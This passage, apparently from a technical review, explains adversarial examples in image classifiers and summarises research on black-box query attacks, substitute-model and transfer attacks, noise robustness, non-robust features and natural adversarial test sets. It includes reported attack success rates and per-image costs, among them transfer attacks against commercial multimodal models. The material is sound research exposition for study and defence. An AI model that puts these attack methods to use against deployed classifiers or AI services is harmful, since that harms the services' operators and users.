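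The theorem assumes that the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the distances involved. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness with the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it. They take the smallest such ball over all points and both sides, and define the curvature as one divided by its radius. The proof requires this radius to be at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary, which is 500 times when m is 1% of d. The condition applies to each pair of neighbouring classes separately, so sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

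They checked the formula on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network and a new random subspace for every image. With m at 1% of d, the average distance was between 10.4 and 11 times the shortest one, close to the predicted 10. The evidence for the curvature condition is weaker. Curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary looked nearly flat. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, also shows slices in which the boundary near an image is highly curved, so how flat it looks depends on the directions of the slice.

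The factor of 10 also depends on the norm. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran PGD inside random m-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional input space. They found that the budget needed for a given success rate grows as √(d/m) under an ℓ2 limit but as d/m under an ℓ∞ limit. Because ℓ∞ caps each coordinate separately, an attacker who controls 1% of the coordinates needs a budget 100 times as large. In the toy model, 31 coordinates with perfectly chosen signs move the score by 31ε, less than the 55ε that random signs typically achieve across all 3,072. Even so, attacks on an ImageNet network became markedly less successful only when the attacker controlled fewer than about 10% of the coordinates.

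### Attacking without the model's weights

An attacker who cannot see inside the model can still measure the slopes. If the toy model reports its score, the attacker can change one colour value, resubmit the image, and calculate that value's weight from the change in score. Finding every weight this way takes 3,073 queries, including one for the original image.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) estimates the gradient using random noise that would be useless as an attack on its own. The method adds a faint random pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and compares the probabilities that the model returns for the two. The difference gives the slope along that pattern. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by its difference, gives an approximate gradient for PGD to follow.

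With a budget of 0.05, this attack made an ImageNet classifier return a randomly chosen wrong label on 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only its top label, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing probability with a measure of how often the model still returned the label they wanted after they added random noise to the image. That worked on 90% of images but took a median of 2.7 million queries. At $2.40 per thousand queries, a price they quote for one commercial classifier, the two attacks would cost about $28 and $6,500 per image.

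Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model and attack that. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had the target model label a small set of images and trained a substitute on those labels. They then used the substitute's gradients to generate new images where its output was changing fastest, had the target label those too, and repeated the process. Substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.2%, 96.2% and 88.9%, respectively, of the inputs altered using the finished substitutes' gradients.

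### Why attacks transfer between models

Substitutes are useful because a change computed on one model often fools another, a property called transfer. In the toy model, this can happen even when the two models have little in common. Suppose a second model's weights have the same signs as the first's on 60% of coordinates, when chance would give 50%. A change chosen for the first model then pushes the second model's score in the intended direction on 60% of coordinates and in the opposite direction on 40%. The net effect is 20% of 3,072ε, or about 614ε, which is eleven times the typical effect of noise.

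Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task have similar gradients because they all resemble the same linear classifier. They tested this by giving a deep network's adversarial images to a purely linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a model designed to be much less linear. Linearity therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of transfer. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitute models correlated with those of the target.

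An attack can also succeed in many different directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) looks for damaging directions at right angles to one another. If the decision boundary is flat and the change can have an ℓ2 length up to ten times the shortest distance to the boundary, as many as 100 such directions can each reach it. Having more of these directions makes two models more likely to share one. Damaging changes still fill a negligible fraction of the input space, so random noise keeps missing them.

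Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace the similarity between models' weak points to how networks store information. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so they have to share directions, and a change aimed at one concept also affects others. Which concepts interfere depends partly on how they are correlated in the training data, so models trained on similar data develop similar weak points. In small artificial networks, the share of attacks that transferred from one model to another rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of concepts became more alike. The researchers do not claim that this is the only cause.

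An attack built on a substitute model may fail on the target. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned. The match between models also matters for input attacks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) concludes that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor choice of substitute rather than a robust target.

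Large commercial models are also vulnerable to transferred attacks. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used freely available image-and-text models to compute perturbations that make one picture pass for another, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. But the rate depends heavily on how success is defined. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a different attack on several models from the same families. Its best method succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time under one strict criterion, which required a similarity score of at least 0.9 for the model's response.

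## Are adversarial errors different from a model's ordinary errors?

Calculated changes to an image produce errors that random noise almost never produces. Those errors may still have the same causes as a classifier's mistakes on noisy or ordinary images. Ford and colleagues argue that they do, and call adversarial examples and errors in noise "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". They say classifiers fail under noise so often that errors very close to clean images should not be surprising.

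### What an error rate in noise reveals about distance

Their argument starts with a linear model, which has a flat decision boundary. Take one image and add Gaussian noise, drawing the change to each colour value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is itself a single draw from the same bell curve, however many coordinates the image has. If the boundary lies at distance d, the share μ of noisy copies that end up beyond it is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t. Solving for d gives

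d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error lies 0.23 from the original. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would lie 0.17 away, closer than the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical copy lies 5.54 away because the noise adds up over all the coordinates, but the nearest error is still 0.23 away, about 24 times closer.

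The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the model improves. Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only increases that distance from 0.23 to 0.48. RobustBench uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and a linear model with no error within that distance could misclassify at most about one noisy copy in 3.5 million.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how far they depart from this formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one with adversarial training) and two ImageNet networks. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained network differed most, and its errors were further from the images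 than predicted. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter.

At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could cause any error found one at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The error rate for one wrong label is therefore a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

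The relationship did not hold for an adversarially trained MNIST network. Pixels in MNIST digits are mostly close to black or white, so a network can learn to round each one, which removes any small change. The network resisted small perturbations, but it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. A model that is far from linear can make few errors close to clean images and many further away.

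### A bound that holds for any model

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumption about the model. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points, with a share μ of them in the error set. For a given μ below one half, the error set is farthest from the rest of the cloud when it consists of everything on one side of a flat boundary. An error set of any other shape is at least as close to the typical noisy copy, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before.

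If a network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to estimate the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error for their five networks. They found that this distance was already close to the maximum possible given each network's error rate on noisy images. Changing the shape of the error set could therefore increase the distance very little, and a large increase would require fewer errors on noisy images.

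The theorem applies to noisy images, and the clean image is not a typical noisy image. It is at the centre of the noisy copies, 5.54 away from most of them in the CIFAR-10 example. A network could classify every image near the clean one correctly and still fail further out, as the MNIST network did. For clean images, the argument that adversarial and ordinary errors are a single phenomenon therefore depends on the measurements.

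Errors on noisy images are also hard to eliminate. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise. Another network was trained and tested at σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the test images, it misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies of each image. If the decision boundary were flat, each of those images would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

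### Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some theorists go further and argue that if images have enough coordinates, even a classifier that makes no ordinary errors must have adversarial examples. Their argument relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, any region that fills at least half the volume comes within a short distance of almost every point. The region that a classifier labels "frog" normally fills less than half of the cube, so the rest fills more than half, and almost every point labelled "frog" must be close to the edge of its region.

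Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine a well-known version of this theorem. It states that an image from a given class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10. At least 93% of images would then have an error within a distance of 1, and 99.9% within 1.5. Two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically about 22.6 apart, so these are very short distances.

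Photographs do not fill the cube evenly, however. If all the frog images are packed into a tiny part of it, U is enormous and the bound can fall below zero, where it gives no information. To estimate how tightly real classes are packed, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images in each class and calculated its volume. For 32 × 32 pictures of vegetable seeds, the average class fitted into a volume of about e^(−0.8 × 3,072), or 10^(−1,067), compared with 1 for the whole cube. With classes this compact, the theorem starts to guarantee errors only when the attacker may change the colour values by about half their range, whereas real attacks typically needed changes of 1% or less.

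The volume estimates are rough. The method requires more images than there are coordinates, so the researchers generated at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and compressing a few hundred or a few thousand originals. But the theorem would apply only if the estimates were wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Even if the classes are compact, a robust classifier exists only if they also lie far enough apart, which nobody has a practical way to check for real photographs.

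Since the theory could not settle the matter, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each at a single size. The networks identified vegetable seeds, dishes of food, or the program that had made an AI-generated image. Some networks had defences, including adversarial training. For each network, the researchers measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest pictures to the largest, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold for food and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated images.

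Attacks on larger pictures therefore need less change per pixel and are harder to see, but the total ℓ2 length of the change did not shrink. If it had stayed the same, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold, because the largest pictures have 39 times as many colour values as the smallest. Converting the results for food gives an ℓ2 length of about 2.0 for the smallest pictures and 5.2 for the largest, so a fixed ℓ2 budget would have made the larger pictures look safer.

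Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks causes this trend. Design can be enough to make a model vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, have adversarial examples even with random weights, before any training. For an input x with d values, the ℓ2 length of the change is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, about the size of one typical colour value. A single gradient step is enough to find it.

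A trained network can be confident that an input belongs to a class even when the input doesn't look like that class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of dimensions in which the resulting inputs varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these inputs varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of a single class varied in only about 10. The region of inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class therefore extends in almost every direction, so it comes close to almost any picture, including pictures of other classes.

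Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that robust accuracy was higher when these regions had fewer dimensions. This correlation does not establish which causes which. The figure of 3,060 also partly reflects the method, since random static itself varies in every dimension. Still, the experiment found many errors, such as classifying static as a cat, that an ordinary test would miss because its photographs include no static.

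### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial errors to patterns that help a network classify correctly, whereas the explanations so far treat them as defects in how a network divides up the input space. Photographs contain patterns that predict the class well, even in new pictures, but that people do not use and that small changes can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with the features people use, such as ears and tails.

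For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function g that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if y · g(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has picked the worst permitted change for each image:

E[ min y · g(x + δ) ] > 0, with the minimum taken over every δ in Δ.

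A non-robust feature is useful on unmodified images but fails this second test.

To find out whether attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then changed its label to that class. A picture that still looked like a frog to people might now be labelled "truck". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs.

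In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each image. In the other, they chose it based on the true class, so the wrong class for every frog was horse, for example. The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned what frogs look like would call every real frog a horse. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table shows accuracy on the unmodified test photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

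| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, wrong label fixed by true class | 43.7% | 33.4% |

A network can thus learn to recognise real trucks from pictures in which people see no trucks, so the perturbations must contain patterns that real trucks also have. With random labels, a perturbation might also add a faint trace of the visible features, and the new network could learn from that. Such a trace cannot explain the result in the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

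Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, rebuilding the training images to keep only the patterns that an adversarially trained network uses. They found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on the rebuilt images helped only against small perturbations. With perturbations of up to 3/255, the network classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255, it classified 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had found new fragile patterns in the rebuilt images.

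In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered other researchers' published comments on their work. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks called the hypothesis a special case of a principle already familiar from research on distribution shift, that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations, which can break when the data change. They cited networks trained on photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail. The photographs looked plain grey to people, but the networks chose the correct class out of 1,000 about half the time. On this view, an attack is a worst-case distribution shift, and noise can break the same correlations.

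Engstrom and colleagues agreed that sensitivity to noise can be a sign of useful but fragile patterns, and that models need to withstand far more than norm-limited perturbations. But they pointed out that most researchers had seen this sensitivity as a flaw that better models would not have. If the fragile patterns help on ordinary photographs, training for higher accuracy does not discourage a network from using them.

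This explanation is compatible with the one Ford and colleagues give. If a network recognises trucks partly by a faint texture, the texture improves its accuracy on clean photographs, noise can hide it, and an attacker can add it to a photograph of a frog. The two explanations differ mainly in what would remove the problem. If a network made fewer errors on noisy images, its nearest errors would usually be further away, but a network could classify every ordinary photograph correctly and still depend on the texture.

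### Flaws that belong to a single network

Some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns at all. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that would fool one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others trained in the same way. The changes fooled that network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD fooled it 52.1% of the time. He then used the changes to repeat the relabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on the resulting images scored 2.5% on the original test set, so it had learned nothing useful about real photographs from these perturbations.

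Ordinary overfitting can make a model vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Nakkiran made a dataset of images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). But when he trained a network until it fitted nearly all of the labels, including the wrong ones, an attacker could change its answer on almost every test image by changing each pixel by at most 0.01. The network was robust when he stopped training before it had memorised the wrong labels.

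Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile patterns were the only cause, but had argued that fixing such flaws would not be enough. To measure how common each cause is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average answer before and after each successful attack on the original. If the average answer hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a flaw in the original network alone. If it changed about as much as it would between two photographs of different classes, the attack had probably changed a pattern that all the networks used.

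At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks moved the copies' answer by less than a tenth of the difference between two classes. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, almost all successful attacks on an ordinary network therefore seem to use shared patterns. The method may understate the role of flaws, because it would count a flaw as a shared pattern if every network of the same design had it.

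Crawford and colleagues also found that the two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little harm, cut the share of single-network flaws at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it left the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter a shared pattern at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

Interference between stored concepts helps to explain why attacks transfer, and it may also explain why adversarial errors exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Ordinary inputs activate only a few features at once, so the interference is weak and the network can suppress it. An attacker can slightly activate many interfering features at once, so that their effects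 add up.

Gorton and Lewis varied how rarely each feature occurred in the training data. When features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and, with one exception, became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only this effect of adversarial training and had to measure the packing indirectly, but the results suggested the same reduction. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary, so the other explanations remain possible.

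### What a common cause would and would not imply

If errors on noisy inputs and errors under attack have a common cause, finding one kind in a model is evidence that it also makes the other. Ford and colleagues conclude that a model that still fails on randomly corrupted images cannot be secure, since an attacker could use those failures too. Fixing the common cause should also reduce both kinds of error, though it may not always do so in practice.

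Adversarial and ordinary errors can have the same cause and still pose different risks. In a linear model, noise and attackers both cause errors by moving the input across the same flat boundary. Suppose such a model misclassifies one noisy picture in a million at σ = 0.1. If a camera photographs the same scene once a second with that much noise, the model will mislabel a picture about once every 12 days. An attacker who knows the weights can cause an error every time, with a change of length 0.48.

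If engineers then doubled the distance to the boundary, the error rate in noise would fall to about one in 10²¹, too low for any test with random noise to measure. The camera's operator would notice only that the rare errors had stopped. The attacker would now need a change of length 0.95, still about a sixth of the length of the camera's noise, and it would still work every time.

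## How do natural shifts and natural adversarial examples differ from an attack?

Random noise and calculated perturbations both alter the pixels of an existing picture, but many hard inputs are not altered versions of another picture. A drawing of a frog or an unedited photograph of a dragonfly, for example, can be hard to classify. Researchers have collected such pictures into standard test sets, and have built others from photographs degraded by fog or a shaky camera. The table compares an attack with three of these test sets, all of which use classes from ImageNet.

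| Case | What changes | Who selects it | Does the selection depend on the model under test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common corruption (ImageNet-C) | Noise, blur, weather or digital damage degrades an ordinary photograph | Benchmark designers, from a fixed list | No |
| Change of style (ImageNet-R) | The object appears as a drawing, toy or sculpture | The artists, and the people who collected their work | No |
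| Natural adversarial example (ImageNet-A) | The photograph is unedited, but the scene is unusual | Researchers, who kept photographs that two particular networks got wrong | Only if one of those two networks is under test |
| Adversarial perturbation | Pixel values move within a budget | An attacker | Yes |

### Common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, which researchers use for testing. Three types add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital distortions such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

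The fog program takes a photograph and a severity level, and draws a new cloud for each picture. It doesn't use any classifier's weights or predictions, so the pictures test a network from 2025 as fairly as one from 2012. A fixed set of adversarial perturbations would not test every model fairly, because a new network unaffected by perturbations computed for an old one might still be easy to attack with perturbations computed for it.

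Some corruptions hide more of the picture than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich measure each network against AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)]

where E(s,c) is the network's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7%, ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for blur like that of frosted glass. On clean photographs, it made only about 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% compared with 43.5%), so corruption cost it part of its lead.

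A second measure, the relative corruption error, compares how much each network's error rises. Suppose AlexNet's error goes from 40% on clean photographs to 80% in fog. A network that goes from 30% to 50% has a corruption error of 50/80, or 62.5%, and a relative corruption error of 20/40, or 50%. For another network that goes from 10% to 45%, the corruption error is 56% and the relative corruption error is 88%. This network is the better choice for a foggy road because it makes fewer mistakes in fog, even though its error rises more. By relative corruption error, ResNet-50 was somewhat less robust than AlexNet.

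A drawback of a fixed file is that developers can train on its particular distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask them not to, and cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not help enough with others. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists several later, broader test sets. One adds ten corruptions that look as unlike the original 15 as possible, and another accounts for the three-dimensional layout of the scene.

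Someone has to choose which corruptions a test includes, but that alone does not make the test an attack. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a description of where a classifier would work and had it choose corruptions from a list. For satellite images, for example, it chose clouds. The choice did not depend on the classifiers being tested, so the results estimate how they would perform in typical bad conditions. Picking whichever corruption did the most damage to each classifier would have been a crude attack.

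Some authors use the word "attack" for both. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) call ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R "black-box attacks" in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, although all 36 models they tested received the same pictures. Their comparison with people comes closer to an attack, because they chose an overlaid geometric pattern that had produced some of the highest error rates in their earlier tests. Six people still labelled more than 93% of the pictures correctly, however opaque the pattern, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply.

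### Drawings, sculptures and texture

In an ordinary photograph, an object's shape and surface texture usually point to the same class. A stylised image keeps the outline but replaces the texture, so if a network's accuracy falls on such images, it must have been relying on texture. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe how Geirhos and coauthors replaced the textures in ImageNet photographs and concluded that classifiers rely on texture and make too little use of shape.

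ImageNet-R tests something similar with pictures that people made for other reasons. It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery and toys. A bronze frog has the shape of a frog but not the texture of its skin, and Wang and colleagues recommend such datasets for measuring how much a model depends on natural textures. A drop in accuracy is harder to attribute to texture here than with stylised images, because a cartoonist also changes the proportions, colours and background.

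A sculpture of a frog lacks the animal's texture, no matter which network classifies it. An attacker can exploit a target network's dependence on texture by leaving the frog's texture in place and adding a faint pattern that the network associates with trucks.

Sculptures also have no perturbation size, because there is no original photograph to subtract. This leaves δ and ε undefined. The usual success rate of an attack is undefined too, since it counts the originals that a model classified correctly but got wrong once they were altered. For test sets without matching originals, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated this rate by comparing a model's accuracy on the set with its accuracy on similar ordinary pictures. They checked the estimate on 684 combinations of model and test for which originals exist, and found that it understated the true rate by about 3 percentage points on average.

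### Collecting photographs that a model gets wrong

A natural adversarial example is an unmodified real input that someone selected because a particular model gets it wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 of them in ImageNet-A. For the dragonfly class, they began with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label wildlife pictures. A basic filter left 8,925, and further automatic selection reduced these to 1,452. They chose 80 of those by hand, about one in every thousand downloads, though they could have chosen hundreds more.

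Two ResNet-50 networks, trained in slightly different ways, filtered the photographs by classifying ten crops of each. The researchers discarded a photograph if the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also allowed each type of mistake, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, to appear at most 15 times, so that a few common mistakes would not fill the set. Finally, they checked the photographs by hand and removed any that were of poor quality, wrongly labelled or showed more than one class.

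This set contains only photographs that the two ResNet-50s misclassify, so their scores on it don't measure how often they fail on dragonflies in general. The set is a more informative test of other networks. In 2019, DenseNet-121, which has a different design, classified only about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, while ordinary classifiers of the time scored over 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. If the two designs had made unrelated mistakes, DenseNet-121 would probably have labelled most of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly.

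After looking at tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned many of the same misleading associations. A network labelled a black and white dragonfly "skunk", apparently because of its colours. A network also labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin. Networks associated wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Wang and colleagues cite later work that found that large, unusual backgrounds were a major cause of the errors on ImageNet-A.

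These shared habits explain why the photographs fool networks that weren't used in the filtering. Adversarial perturbations transfer for a similar reason, since networks trained on similar data have similar weak points. But an attacker adjusts each perturbation to one network's gradients, and some of that adjustment may be useless against another network. The filter could only keep or discard photographs, without changing them, so it mostly found scenes that were hard for any network trained on ImageNet at the time.

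### Current scores on natural images and under attack

The ImageNet-A photographs have not changed since the filtering ended in 2019, while models have improved. The table gives results for large models that were trained on huge collections of images and then tested on ImageNet classes. In a zero-shot test, the model compares each picture with the written names of the classes. In a linear probe, researchers use ImageNet photographs to train only a linear classifier on the output of the unchanged model. The figures for PEcore G and SigLIP 2 come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), those for DINOv3 from *DINOv3* (2025), and those for CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, from *Double Visual Defense* (2025).

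| Model | Test | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore G | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% | 96.5% |
| SigLIP 2 (g-opt) | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| DINOv3 (7B) | Linear probe | 88.4% | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| CLIP (L/14-336) | Zero-shot | 76.6% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CLIP (L/14-336), attacked at 4/255 | Zero-shot | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PEcore G scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, but this does not mean that the unusual photographs are easier to classify, because the two tests use different sets of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them nearly identical, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. ImageNet-A has only 200, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose so that any mistake would be glaring.

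Training data seem to explain much of the progress since 2019. *Double Visual Defense* reports results for two CLIP models of the same design, trained on different collections of about 400 million captioned pictures each. Their ImageNet scores differed by less than 3 percentage points, but one scored 70.8% on ImageNet-A and the other 46.5%. OpenAI has kept the better model's collection private, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained photographs similar to those in ImageNet-A, or even some of the same ones.

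Whether a test set counts as a distribution shift therefore depends on the model's training data, even when the selection of pictures does not depend on the model, as with ImageNet-R. A network trained only on ImageNet photographs has had little exposure to embroidered frogs, but PEcore G was trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures from public sources, so embroidery may be familiar to it.

A model that scores well on unusual photographs can still fail under small perturbations. In *Double Visual Defense*, CLIP misclassified all 1,000 images randomly chosen from each test set under an attack at 4/255. At 1/255, a single colour step, another version of CLIP fell from 67.4% to 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). So a model can recognise a frog in most drawings and sculptures and still mislabel a clear photograph of one after a change this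 small.

These attacks were on CLIP, not on the newer PEcore and SigLIP 2. Those models learn in the same basic way, by matching pictures to captions, so they probably share the weakness unless their developers trained them to resist attacks. Defences help. In *Text as Partial Constraint*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that kept 64.1% accuracy on ImageNet under attack.

Results for models that answer questions about pictures are more mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found two such models vulnerable to PGD, but one of them, Llama 3.2 Vision, lost only about 10 percentage points of accuracy, even as the limit on perturbation size increased. The model may resist such changes well, or the attack may have failed to use the larger limit, as gradient searches sometimes do.

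A defence against perturbations can make a model worse on natural images. *Double Visual Defense* tested a version of CLIP given extra training, called TeCoA, on attacked ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255 was 42.5%, compared with zero for undefended CLIP. But accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-A photographs fell from 70.8% to 19.8%. The suggested explanation is that the extra training fitted the model too closely to ImageNet, which is much less varied than CLIP's original training data.

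### Searching inside the training distribution

Researchers find natural adversarial examples by sifting through existing photographs. With computer-generated scenes, they can search for new ones. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million pictures of 3D objects, choosing the camera position and lighting at random from fixed ranges. They then trained several networks on these pictures. For objects in the training set, the networks' accuracy on new pictures generated the same way ranged from 58% to 82%.

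They then took pictures that a network had classified correctly and looked for a nearby camera position that would make it fail. Their method, an evolutionary search that needs no gradients, tries a batch of small changes and concentrates the next batch around the most damaging ones. It found a failing view in over 71% of cases, with an average change of only 1.83% in the camera's position. When they searched over the lighting instead, they succeeded in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%.

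Every picture the search found could also have appeared in the random test, because the search kept the camera and lights within the ranges used in training. An adversarial example therefore doesn't have to come from outside the training distribution. As a group, though, the pictures are a distribution shift, because the search returns only errors, while a random sample contains mostly pictures that the network gets right.

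These networks got at least 18% of random pictures wrong, but Madan and colleagues also found errors close to correctly classified inputs in networks that classified over 99% of new inputs correctly. They trained these more accurate networks on artificial data, in which each input was a list of numbers from one of two ranges that did not overlap. Unless the training set was extremely large, the search found an error within the training ranges near almost every input that the network had classified correctly. With 20 numbers per input, enough training data stopped most searches from succeeding. With 100 numbers, this took almost 100 times as much data, and with 500, ten million examples were not enough.

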